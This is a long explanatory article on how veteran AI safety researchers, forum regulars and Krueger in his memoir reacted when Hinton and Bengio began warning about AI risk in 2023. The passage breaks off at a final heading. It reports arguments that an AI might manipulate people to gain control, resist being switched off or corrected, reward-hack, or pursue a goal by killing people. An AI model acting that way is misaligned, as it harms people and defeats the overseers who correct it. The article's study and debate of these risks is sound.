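# How long-time AI safety researchers reacted when Hinton and Bengio began warning about AI

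## The 2023 warnings and the people who had warned before

In the spring of 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the computer scientists who founded deep learning, began warning publicly that advanced AI could endanger humanity. Deep learning is the technique behind ChatGPT and most other current AI. It uses neural networks, programs with many layers of simple adjustable units, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for this work, and the press often calls the three the godfathers of AI.

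When the machine learning pioneers Hinton and Bengio began warning about AI in 2023, other people had been giving much the same warning for ten or twenty years. Many of them worked outside machine learning, and people in the field often dismissed them. Those who gave the earlier warnings had already built up their own institutions, donors, vocabulary and quarrels. They now had to decide how far to welcome the endorsement, how much it proved, whether Hinton and Bengio had understood the older arguments, and who should get the credit.

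### The argument and its early advocates

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The usual argument that AI poses such a risk rests on the problem of alignment, which is making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The argument doesn't require the system to hate people. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), Bengio gives the example of someone who asks a very capable system to fix climate change without clearly specifying what counts as harm. The system designs a virus that kills much of the population, because people are the main obstacle to the goal.

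Researchers divide the problem into outer alignment, which means specifying the right goal, and inner alignment, which means ensuring that the trained system adopts that goal. Bengio uses a comparison with companies to illustrate how outer alignment fails. People want useful goods and services without harm, but that is hard to write into law, so legislators settle for letting companies maximise profit within legal limits, and some companies then find loopholes or lobby to change the limits. Inner alignment can fail because training rewards behaviour, and a system might behave well in training for some reason that stops producing good behaviour later.

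Three heavily overlapping groups made this case before 2023. One was the rationalists, who gathered around LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays. Yudkowsky, who has no university post, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a critical account of the field, traces modern alignment research to his work, and many prominent researchers credit his writing, including a long Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them in.

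Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, became the field's main funders. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is probably the best known of them. The sums were small at first. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, and noted a $10 million gift from Elon Musk to another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, for research grants. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into the field since January 2024.

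A few academics had also warned about AI. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the argument to a general audience with *Superintelligence* (2014). Stuart Russell of Berkeley was hard to call an outsider because he had co-written the standard AI textbook. He opened a research centre on the problem in 2016 and published *Human Compatible* in 2019. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and credits a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning their philosophical worry into a technical agenda of five problems, including reward hacking, where a system collects its reward without doing the task.

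Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who worked on AI ethics at Google, had also warned early, but about harms that AI systems were already causing. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that Mitchell was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade of influence at Google, especially after Gebru's ouster in 2020, and that he was now skipping over discrimination and hate speech "to worry about something farther off." That is a serious complaint, but it comes from people who had other priorities from the start. The long-time safety researchers were in a stranger position, because Hinton was adopting their own view.

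### The objection that no real expert agreed

Before 2023, skeptics often dismissed these groups' concerns because of who did and didn't share them. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex many rationalists read, described this in his 2015 post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He recalled that around 2007 the usual reply was to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed it. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Musk said they were worried, skeptics replied that academics and businesspeople might believe such things but the experts who build AI never would. Journalists who made this point tended to quote the same few researchers, including Andrew Ng and LeCun.

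Alexander answered with a counter-list. He included only professors at good schools with many highly cited papers, or respected scientists at big companies, and only if they had made several strong statements about a near-term singularity (runaway progress once machines improve themselves) or about extreme risk from superintelligent AI. Ten living researchers qualified, but neither Hinton nor Bengio was among them. The ten included Russell; Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind; Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning; and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a builder of neural networks. Some of the ten were not especially alarmed. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, looked forward to robots as humanity's heirs. Krakovna (2015) shared the list with readers of the Future of Life Institute's website in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*.

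The dispute resumed the next year with a survey. Oren Etzioni, a well-known AI researcher, asked fellows of the field's main professional association when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 people answered. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni treated 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and published the results under a subtitle claiming that few of the people who should know "believe AI is a threat to humanity."

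Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat, and that a person can expect it in forty years and still think it dangerous. Russell was one of the respondents who had chosen "more than 25 years". Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about the danger, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or catastrophic for humanity.

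Dafoe and Russell were clearly right on the narrow point, but a survey was a weak answer to an objection that was really about prestige. Alexander had already conceded that people who take human-level AI seriously might be more likely to fill in Bostrom's questionnaires. An anonymous majority also does less for a cause than one famous scientist. Meanwhile, the field's standing in universities stayed low. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared the suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion.

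Hinton and Bengio mattered so much because, after May 2023, people could no longer say that no leading deep learning researcher shared safety researchers' worry. This was true regardless of what their agreement proved about the danger itself.

### March to May 2023

Bengio acted before Hinton. He co-signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement from Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded. The signers asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson named other signers, including Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and the investor Jaan Tallinn, all of whom had worked on AI risk for years. Yudkowsky thought the letter did not go nearly far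 enough. In a TIME article also dated 29 March, he wrote that there was no plan, and that if the work continued "we are all going to die."

In April, Bengio explained his signature in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, and his position was more cautious than the list of his fellow signatories suggests. He wrote that he would probably not have signed a year earlier, but progress had surprised him. He described what malicious or careless people could do with such systems in the coming years as likely and very dangerous, and stressed that nobody was claiming GPT-4 would become autonomous. He also distanced himself from much of the longtermist writing on existential risk, which holds that the far future should weigh heavily in moral choices now. He argued that distant risks are uncertain and that people alive today are already suffering tangible harm.

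On 1 May, the New York Times reported that Hinton, who was 75, had left Google so that he could speak freely. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) covered his departure the same day and reported his regret about his life's work. Fortune (2023) quoted an interview in which he said that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI systems would become more intelligent than people, and that they were now very close to it.

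Hinton explained the worry at a conference two days after the New York Times report, in a talk that Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* covers in detail. He said digital systems have an advantage over brains because many copies can run at once and share what each one learns. He predicted that someone would eventually let such systems set their own subgoals, and that the systems would learn that more control helps with almost any goal and that they can gain it by manipulating people. He had no solution. He thought stopping development might be rational, but that competition between companies and countries made it unlikely.

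Bengio told O'Brien on the day of that talk that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns and that they differed mainly in temperament, with Hinton being the pessimist. Bengio published *How Rogue AIs May Arise* later in May, according to the chronology of jai, who wrote a video script about these events for the Effective Altruism Forum. By then his argument centred on loss of control. He reasoned that brains are biological machines, so computers can in principle match and then surpass them, and that a superintelligent system with its own goals could be catastrophic unless those goals strictly included human well-being. Somebody might build such a system on purpose, or competing companies and armies might build one by accident. Bengio claimed only that this could happen, and he cited "over two decades of work in AI safety" as evidence that alignment is difficult. He thanked both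 Hinton and Krueger for comments on the draft, so at least one of the earlier advocates had read it before publication.

On 30 May both men signed the extinction statement, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The signers said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as ..." Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Krueger was also involved in the statement. The organisers first showed the text to a few prominent scientists, including Hinton, and it then reached the companies. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said he had kept it short because a long list of policies would dilute the message.

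The organisers directly addressed the old objection. They wrote on the web page for the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* that they wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, so that each worried expert would know about the others. Hendrycks told Roose it was a common misconception, even in the field, that there were only "a handful of doomers". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) introduced Hinton and Bengio as the two most cited computer scientists in the world.

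LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta, did not sign. Two weeks later, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported that he had called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". The three prize-winners had split two to one, so people who appealed to the pioneers' authority also had to address LeCun's disagreement.

Bengio gave the fullest account of his change of mind later that year. He had read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* around 2019 and followed the reasoning, but he still expected human-level AI to be decades or centuries away, and he carried on with his research while "looking the other way". ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to shorten that estimate to 5 to 20 years, which he gave with 90% confidence in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. If that account is accurate, he changed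 his mind mostly because he now expected human-level AI sooner, since he had already known the argument for about four years.

Neither man has gone back to his old position. In 2025, as BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reports, both backed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and Bengio started LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI designs.

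### Where the reactions come from

Nearly everything known about how long-time safety researchers reacted to these warnings comes from what they chose to say publicly in LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum threads, blog posts, memoirs, testimony to legislators, and interviews. Forums are a more natural source for this field than for most, because many alignment researchers publish on LessWrong first, or only there. Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual machine learning venues, and Transformer quotes one of the reasons from his 2023 post: "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

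Such a record contains many reasons for people's reactions, but it is a poor sample because the people in it know each other. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography of the field by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who found close-knit networks, shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and some risk that everyone ends up thinking alike. Ten approving comments under a post about Hinton may therefore represent far fewer than ten independent judgments. Dates matter too, since a forum comment from the first week of May 2023 records an immediate reaction, while a memoir written two years later also reflects what its author has learned since.

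The largest gap in the public record is probably at the AI companies, where many experienced safety researchers worked in 2023. Transformer reports that from about 2022, firms such as OpenAI and DeepMind tightened restrictions on what staff could publish and post. One former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who closely reviewed papers and blog posts. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of what they thought of Hinton or Bengio. The same is true of people who, by Hendrycks's account, had voiced their concerns only in private, and of anyone who doesn't post.

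No survey seems to have asked safety researchers about the pioneers. The well-known surveys, including Bostrom's and Etzioni's, covered AI researchers in general and their views on when advanced AI would arrive or how it would turn out. So nobody knows what share of long-time safety researchers felt grateful, vindicated or annoyed in May 2023, and a claim about what "the AI safety community" felt is a guess based on the online threads the speaker has read.

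## Welcome and gratitude in the first weeks

People who had worried about AI for years could welcome Hinton and Bengio for different reasons. They could be grateful that someone had made a sacrifice, pleased to have useful allies whatever they thought of their reasoning, or respectful of how the two men thought and eager to learn from them. These reasons often go together, but not always. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of deep learning, was not a veteran of the x-risk debate, but his response to Hinton shows how one can be present without the others. He wrote in *AI risks, short-term and long* that he and Hinton were not known for getting along, but that he sent Hinton a word of appreciation the day the news broke. They then compared notes, found that they agreed the risk was serious, and continued to disagree about the technical details.

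On the forums where long-time safety researchers gathered, most of the first reactions were about how useful Hinton's and Bengio's warnings would be, and fewer people thanked the two men outright than one might expect. Respect for their thinking was more uneven. Bengio got more of it at first, probably because he had published an argument that people could check line by line, while Hinton was mostly giving interviews. Many of the commenters are hard to identify, and some may have been new to the subject.

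### The threads on Hinton's departure

Shai (2023) started a LessWrong thread about the resignation the same day, titled *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*. The post quoted the New York Times report and added that Hinton had already seemed to consider AI dangerous, but that leaving his job over it looked significant. Regular readers already knew of his concern. In March Hinton had told CBS it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity, and someone had posted a transcript of the passage on LessWrong because news articles were quoting the phrase without its context.

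One commenter under Shai's post wanted the alignment community to contact Hinton and coordinate messaging with him, since he had suddenly become the most prominent and credible public voice on AI risk. The commenter didn't know who should do it but hoped someone was already working on it. Another replied that Yudkowsky had reached out to Hinton on Twitter "pretty much immediately". The first commenter wasn't sure Hinton had seen the tweet and still wanted somebody to try harder.

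This exchange is second-hand evidence about Yudkowsky, and neither commenter quoted him. It suggests that he approached Hinton quickly and in public, a month after writing in TIME that everyone was going to die. It doesn't settle whether he was thankful, impressed, or just saw an opportunity. Many other people also wanted to talk to Hinton. Fortune reported that Hinton said he had been getting a request every two minutes since he announced his resignation, and that he was willing to share his views with Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk and the White House.

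People who talk of wanting to "coordinate messaging" with Hinton are treating him as an ally. They assume that the older group has a message and Hinton has an audience, which leaves open whether he might have something to teach them. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it could be really valuable if someone got Hinton to sit down for three hours or more with Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, or with other experienced alignment researchers. This could have meant a tutorial for a newcomer or a conversation between equals. Agreeing on talking points would take far less than three hours, so the commenter presumably cared what Hinton thought, or at least what he would think afterwards. Christiano would have had plenty to discuss, since he had just published his own probabilities for how AI might turn out and called it the most likely reason he would die.

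Neither thread quotes Christiano, Russell, Tegmark or Bostrom on the resignation, so both record the mood of forum regulars much better than that of the field's senior figures. But Russell and Tegmark had signed the March letter alongside Bengio, so they were already working with him before May.

A surprising amount of the early discussion was about whether Hinton had said what the newspapers reported. A commenter under Shai's post warned that Cade Metz, who wrote the Times story, had written a notorious article about Scott Alexander. Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum quoted Hinton's correction, in which Hinton said Metz had implied that he left Google to criticise it. Hinton said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly.

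By 4 May, enough people suspected the Times of spinning Hinton's views that Sotala (2023) gathered his interviews and tweets in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The comments left little doubt that he was worried. He had told MIT Technology Review that he used to think existential risk was far off and now thought it serious and fairly close. On Twitter he predicted that AI would become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence", and said he might be totally wrong.

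People who had waited years for a scientist of this rank to agree with them spent the first week checking that he did. This was a little odd but sensible, because if opponents could show that he had been misquoted, citing him would be worse than having no ally. Readers who already distrusted the reporter had an extra reason to check.

### Reservations about his record

Hinton had told the Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. One commenter on *Geoff Hinton Quits Google* replied that Hinton was among the few people who definitely could not say this. The commenter then called the news "based as hell", internet slang for admirably indifferent to what others think. The economist Joshua Gans, writing from outside the safety field, also objected that not many people had taken a thirty-year bet on neural networks and proved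 everyone else wrong.

Critics of Hinton's excuse have a point, because few researchers believed in neural networks when he took them up as a graduate student in 1972. The best defence of the excuse is that Bengio and LeCun were working on related methods by the time of his breakthrough in 2012, so deep learning would probably still have come without him, but later. This is a weaker excuse than the one he offered, though, and even a few years' delay would have been worth a lot to people who think the world needs more time to solve alignment.

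Another commenter cited a 2015 profile of Bostrom in The New Yorker. In it, Bostrom asks Hinton why he is doing the research if he expects it to end badly. Hinton replies that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth is that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Asked whether people could control such a system, he says that less intelligent things don't have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. The commenter thought Hinton seemed more responsible now.

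That old exchange is awkward for Hinton because the argument he gave in 2015 is nearly the one he gave CNN in May 2023, so he can't say that nobody had told him. He said he had thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer believed this. Readers of the profile could fairly conclude that he had understood the basic problem all along, and had changed his forecast and his conduct.

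If Hinton's forecast was what had changed, his skill at forecasting mattered. Someone in the thread asked for his past predictions about AI and could recall only one. In 2016, Hinton had said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. The commenter treated this prediction as still open, to be judged in November 2026.

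One person replied that much of a radiologist's work is guiding procedures on patients, which is harder to automate than reading images. Another thought Hinton had been mostly right about the technology but completely wrong about the consequences, since deep learning already beat the average radiologist on many tasks, yet demand for radiologists was as high as ever, especially in Canada. When a third person objected that Hinton had allowed himself ten years, the second conceded that the matter wasn't settled and offered a friendly bet.

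The commenters were checking Hinton's record to decide whether to believe his new estimate of 5 to 20 years. They were taking his opinion seriously, since people who only want an endorsement don't check the endorser's past forecasts. The radiology case partly answered their question by suggesting that he may be better at judging what networks can learn than what institutions will do with them.

### From thanks to admiration

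Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, gave Hinton the clearest thanks for making a difficult admission. In that week's issue, he said he appreciated Hinton's honesty and, even more, his willingness to say that he had been wrong about something very important and that his own work had been harmful.

Telling the world's press that he partly regretted his life's work was probably a bigger sacrifice for Hinton than leaving Google at 75, on good terms. Zvi had mixed feelings about the departure. He understood that Hinton wanted to avoid a conflict of interest, but he also wanted warnings to come from people who still worked at the AI companies. So although resigning made Hinton's warning look sincere, it may also have made him a less useful ally.

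Zvi said the news left him more hopeful. He was puzzled, though, by someone who had made a bet about AI doom with the economist Robin Hanson and paid a 10% penalty to get out of it after only four days. Zvi thought that person had concluded far too much from Hinton's announcement.

A week later, Zvi included a section called "Geoffrey Hinton Watch" in *AI #11*. He opened it by saying that Hinton did not speak often but that when he did, "it is fire." Most of it covered Hinton's replies to other scientists on Twitter. Pedro Domingos, a machine learning professor, had written that most AI researchers thought the idea of AI ending civilisation was baloney. Hinton answered that for a long time most people had thought the earth was flat, and asked how Domingos planned to stop something much smarter than us from manipulating us into giving it control. When Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and analogy,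 suggested asking cognitive scientists when machines would become smarter than people, Hinton replied, "I am a cognitive scientist."

Much of this was pleasure at having a strong advocate on their side. In the same issue, Zvi linked to an hour-long recording of Hinton that he hadn't yet had time for. He also shared, without complaint, an interview in which Hinton denied ever saying that AI development should stop. Hinton thought that stopping was impossible and that AI could do wonderful things, and he asked for equal effort on preventing the bad consequences. Zvi strongly opposed training the next generation of models at all, but disagreeing with Hinton on the biggest practical question did not lessen his enthusiasm.

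By the end of May, Zvi had a more substantive reason to respect Hinton. Hinton had said in a lecture that he had long assumed the brain was the better learning system, but that large language models had changed his mind. He now doubted that any biological learning method was as efficient as backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks by working backwards from their errors. Zvi had just published a long list of questions that people's estimates of doom depend on, and it left out whether brains learn less efficiently than backpropagation. He explained that the list was about the consequences of AGI and not whether anyone would build it, but admitted that the point hadn't occurred to him.

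In the same lecture, Hinton told AI developers to put as much effort into keeping their systems under control as into making them better. Zvi noted that many people would call this demand crazy, then defended it. He argued that every company, family and society already uses a large share of its resources to keep its members working roughly toward its goals, and that OpenAI, which did months of safety checks before releasing GPT-4, would have had no product to sell without them. He added that he had only recently come to think this way and hadn't heard many others express it.

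Hinton was less tactful toward the long-time safety researchers. He said in that lecture that if superintelligence might arrive in five years, the problem could not be left to philosophers and needed people with practical experience. Bostrom is a philosopher, and much of the early work on the subject looked like philosophy. Zvi quoted the remark without objecting to it.

### The replies to Bengio's post

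A user copied the full text of Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* into a LessWrong post. An early commenter called it great and said it clearly indicated that Bengio, a Turing Award winner, understood the arguments, which almost certainly meant his concern was real. LessWrong readers believed that many earlier critics had failed to understand those arguments. The commenter also recommended the post as an introduction for outsiders, partly because it avoided jargon and in-group references, and found it uniquely useful because it came from "an AI person instead of an AI safety person."

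One commenter was glad Bengio had written that even if we learned how to build safe superintelligent systems, it wasn't clear how we could prevent others from building dangerous ones. The commenter said this point was "currently in want of a champion" and explained why people so rarely raised it. If nobody can align an AI system, the first very powerful one is a disaster and later ones hardly matter. If somebody aligns a true superintelligence, it can presumably deal with any rivals. The danger Bengio described arises between these two cases, when aligned systems exist but are too weak or too poorly coordinated to police the world, and somebody builds a misaligned one that improves itself quickly. Misaligned systems might even have an advantage in that race, because a system that has to preserve complicated human values while it rewrites itself faces a harder technical problem than one that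 can end up with any values.

A reply added a political difficulty. If preventing rogue AI required shutting down open-source development, and people regarded any AI that did so as unaligned, the safe system would have to persuade them, and they would have to trust it enough to listen. The participants in this exchange were examining one of Bengio's sentences rather than invoking his name.

Other readers pointed out gaps, such as the thin treatment of inner alignment, and one wrote a long comment listing disagreements as topics for anyone who wanted to engage with Bengio directly. Such criticism is probably a form of respect. Another commenter welcomed Bengio's comparison of AI systems with companies, but it made them more pessimistic, because people have been trying to keep companies and governments in line for centuries with poor results.

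One reply came from a commenter who had asked Bengio about existential risk nine years earlier, at his tutorial at a 2014 Canadian AI conference in Montreal. The commenter, then a master's student presenting a paper at the conference, had probably phrased the question in the vocabulary of Yudkowsky's essays. Bengio jokingly asked whether the student was a journalist. He then gave a hedged answer, as far as the commenter could remember, to the effect that current AI was still very far from such concerns.

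Bengio was right about the AI of 2014, but the student had been asking about the long run and had reason to feel brushed off. Still, the comment shows no resentment. Its author was glad that Bengio was taking the matter more seriously, and counted him and Hinton as about half of the godfathers of AI (with LeCun and perhaps Schmidhuber missing). The commenter hoped the two would draw some of the top researchers they knew into AI safety, or at least make the subject more respectable.

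### Zvi on the extinction statement

When the extinction statement appeared on 30 May, Zvi called it "one very good sentence". He was pleased that CNN and the New York Times had emphasised extinction. He noted that no one laughed this time, whereas a question about AI killing everyone had drawn laughter at an earlier White House briefing. He had also signed the statement, and remarked that the organisers' public list had left him off.

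Zvi put Hinton and Bengio first in his own list of notable signers of the statement. He was more excited that the heads of the three leading AI labs had signed, because the warning was now "coming from inside the house", which he had felt was lacking when Hinton left Google. He quoted Paul Crowley, who thought that people who had met the idea of existential risk with nothing but snark would have to find a new routine, and Liron Shapira, who declared the era of character assassination over. Zvi replied that it would not end while humans lived. There was already evidence for his view, as other people were calling the statement a marketing strategy or a plan by the big companies to shut out competitors.

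A later video script by jai about Hinton and Bengio's warnings showed even more clearly how useful the two men were. The script explained that the Turing Award is comparable to the Nobel Prize before telling viewers what they feared.

Cate Hall gave the warmest expression of gratitude among the reactions Zvi collected, and she directed it to friends and acquaintances rather than to the pioneers. She responded to the famous signatures by writing that she was flooded with love and gratitude for those who had worked on the problem for a decade, without such prominent support, "in the face of mockery or indifference".

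### Thanking someone who helped create the danger

Some people both admired and criticized Hinton, who had helped create the danger he was warning about. Readers of Sotala's collection argued about how grateful to be for his warning. One had watched an interview in which Hinton said he would spend his time watching Netflix, being with his children and working on one of his own algorithms. This reader found that a little sad, but granted that lending his credibility to the cause was already an amazing thing. Another answered that Hinton was 75, that many people would have retired ten years earlier, and that anything he did was beyond the call of duty. Someone replied that he was also one of the main people who had brought the field to this point, "so this feels a little different", but did not say that Hinton was obliged to do more.

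The researchers disagreed about whether the warning was a favour or something Hinton and Bengio owed. People usually owe thanks when someone does more than he has to. If a man carelessly starts a fire and then calls the fire brigade, he has done the least anyone could ask, and his neighbours are unlikely to thank him.

Hinton's case looks more like a whistleblower's. Whistleblowers have often taken part in what they expose, and they may well have had a duty to speak. People thank them anyway, because speaking took sacrifice and most others with the same duty kept quiet. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, apparently thinking along these lines, recommended an older post about Leo Szilárd and Daniel Ellsberg. Szilárd, a physicist, urged the United States to build the atomic bomb and later tried to stop its use on Japanese cities. Ellsberg worked on American nuclear war plans before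 he leaked the Pentagon Papers. Many people admire both men while acknowledging their earlier work.

Hinton's critics blamed him for continuing the research after he had seen the argument, and the New Yorker interview makes that criticism hard to dismiss. Zvi thanked him for admitting it. The two responses are compatible because they concern different acts.

Hinton's value as an ally is closely tied to the blame placed on him. The commenter said that nobody else would have done his work, and that claim also explains why the press was listening to him. If he had been replaceable, he would have had less to regret, but far fewer people would have heard his warnings.

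Safety researchers also had a tactical reason to be warm to late converts, whether or not the converts deserved thanks. Andrew Critch, who had worked at MIRI and was the first employee of Russell's centre at Berkeley, argued that spring that LeCun had offered thoughtful opinions about AI until several safety experts were incredibly rude to him. After that, Critch said, LeCun's arguments got much worse. Critch feared the same would happen with the heads of the AI labs. Zvi agreed that people should be nicer, but he didn't accept rudeness as an excuse for LeCun, and he thought the lab heads had earned better treatment by behaving more reasonably. Critch's account is hard to test, since LeCun may have hardened for other reasons. If it is even partly true, researchers who were still undecided in May 2023 had some reason to watch how the safety forums treated Hinton.

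## Being proved right, and about what

Some of the people who welcomed Hinton and Bengio also felt vindicated. But someone who worried about AI in 2010 could have been making any of several claims, and the events of 2023 supported some of them more than others.

The safety researchers' most modest claim was that the subject deserved serious attention from scientists and governments. A stronger one was that particular arguments were correct, such as the argument that a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. The boldest was that AI would kill everyone or take control from humanity unless the world changed course. People can be right about one of these claims and wrong about the others. For example, tracking asteroids makes sense even if none hits a city for a thousand years, and someone can predict a war correctly for bad reasons.

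Hinton and Bengio's warnings gave the most support to the claim that AI risk deserved attention, since they removed the usual excuse for ignoring it. They gave less support to safety researchers' specific arguments, because both men had mainly changed their forecasts. Both now argue in their own words that people could lose control of AI, which surely gives those arguments some support, although people disagree about how much.

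Hinton and Bengio's agreement gives the least support to the claim that the harm will come, since they think it less likely than the most pessimistic researchers do. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to MIRI's position, quotes Hinton calling a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years "a reasonable number", and in April 2024 putting the existential threat above 50%. *The Problem* itself calls extinction the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Someone who puts the risk at 10% can still support the same policies as someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain.

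### Krueger and Bengio in Montreal

David Krueger, who studied under Bengio from 2013, is the best-documented case of a researcher who waited a long time for others to agree. In 2026 he published a memoir in instalments, *Diary of a "Doomer"*, and the third instalment covers the era of large language models.

Krueger first heard about deep learning in 2009, as an undergraduate doing neuroscience research in Houston. A professor gave an impromptu five-minute lecture on it and ended with the conventional wisdom that neural networks didn't work. In late 2012, just after Hinton's team had won the most competitive image recognition contest, Krueger took Hinton's online course without knowing who Hinton was. Krueger had assumed that human-level AI was at least a century away, but now thought it might take a couple of decades.

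He also knew that people in obscure parts of the internet were arguing that AI might take over. He was never quite convinced that a superintelligent system would necessarily want to, but he saw plenty of reasons people might recklessly or negligently build one that did. As far as he knows, he was the second person to enter the field largely because he feared human extinction.

When Krueger arrived in Montreal for his master's degree, with Bengio as one of his supervisors, he wanted to find out why the experts weren't worried. He thought they might have good reasons, might look forward to AI replacing humanity, or might not have considered the question. Mostly they hadn't considered it, though he met a few who looked forward to humanity's replacement. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth" and that it was hard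 to predict anything after that, and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the disagreement public in 2014. Krueger recalls that nearly all AI researchers resented the press coverage, which they saw as ignorant speculation, and that Bengio blamed it on people reading too much science fiction. Bengio played down the concerns on Radio-Canada, then sent the broadcast to his research group's mailing list with an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's first open letter on AI.

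Krueger answered on the list, in an email reprinted in his memoir. He wrote that he agreed more with the alarmists, though not entirely, and that the research agenda attached to the letter was too calm. He wanted "a radical refocusing of research". He thought political change mattered even more, because companies and countries would put the immediate benefits of powerful AI ahead of the long-term risk. He also quoted the agenda's explanation that a system choosing the best way to finish a task will naturally avoid being stopped, including by people who want to deactivate or alter it. Researchers call a system that accepts such correction corrigible, and Krueger pointed out that nobody yet knew how to design one. The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

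The email is the most valuable part of the memoir because Krueger wrote it at the time, and it is more careful than his remark about eating the earth. In a footnote, he conceded that nobody had proved that AI would seek power and survival by default, only that these were plausible intermediate goals. Krueger had this argument as a student, years before Hinton made much the same one in public in May 2023. Krueger's forecast about his own profession was worse. He told the list that the study of these risks was rapidly becoming a reputable scientific field, which his later remarks to Transformer contradict.

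The main source for Bengio's side of the dispute is Krueger's memory. Krueger most vividly remembers Bengio arguing in person that whales have bigger brains than humans and aren't superintelligent, which he treats as typical of the poor objections he has heard ever since. But Krueger doesn't record which claim Bengio was answering. The argument would be a poor answer to the claim that superintelligence is dangerous, but a fair one to the claim that a bigger network is automatically smarter.

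Krueger credits Bengio with softening quickly. By his account, Bengio went from roughly "this is nonsense" to thinking that the concern was valid and that a few people should work on it, but that other problems were more pressing. Andrew Ng, by contrast, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars.

Bengio's own account of his change of mind starts later, when he read a draft of Russell's book. The two accounts are compatible, but Krueger's is less flattering to Bengio. If it is accurate, one of Bengio's own students had made the case to him at length some years before he read Russell. The commenter who raised existential risk at Bengio's 2014 tutorial also remembers being put off.

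Krueger's memoir is still one participant's recollection, written about a decade later, and he admits that he doesn't remember the conversation over drinks very well. He also now campaigns on the issue. For Humanity, a podcast about AI risk, interviewed him about Evitable, the nonprofit he founded, and his belief that less than five years remain to change course.

It counts in the account's favour that he told the same story before he had been vindicated. Krueger (2023), in *Facing ai extinction*, outlined it in New Scientist in April 2023, before Hinton resigned. He wrote that he had assumed researchers must have good reasons not to worry, but had concluded after ten years in the field that the main reasons were cultural and historical. After several cycles of hype, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and they were too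 quick to dismiss outsiders who did ask. He also repeated his old point about incentives. He thought many people would deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful and a 1% chance of escaping their control and killing everyone.

### How deep learning researchers received Russell

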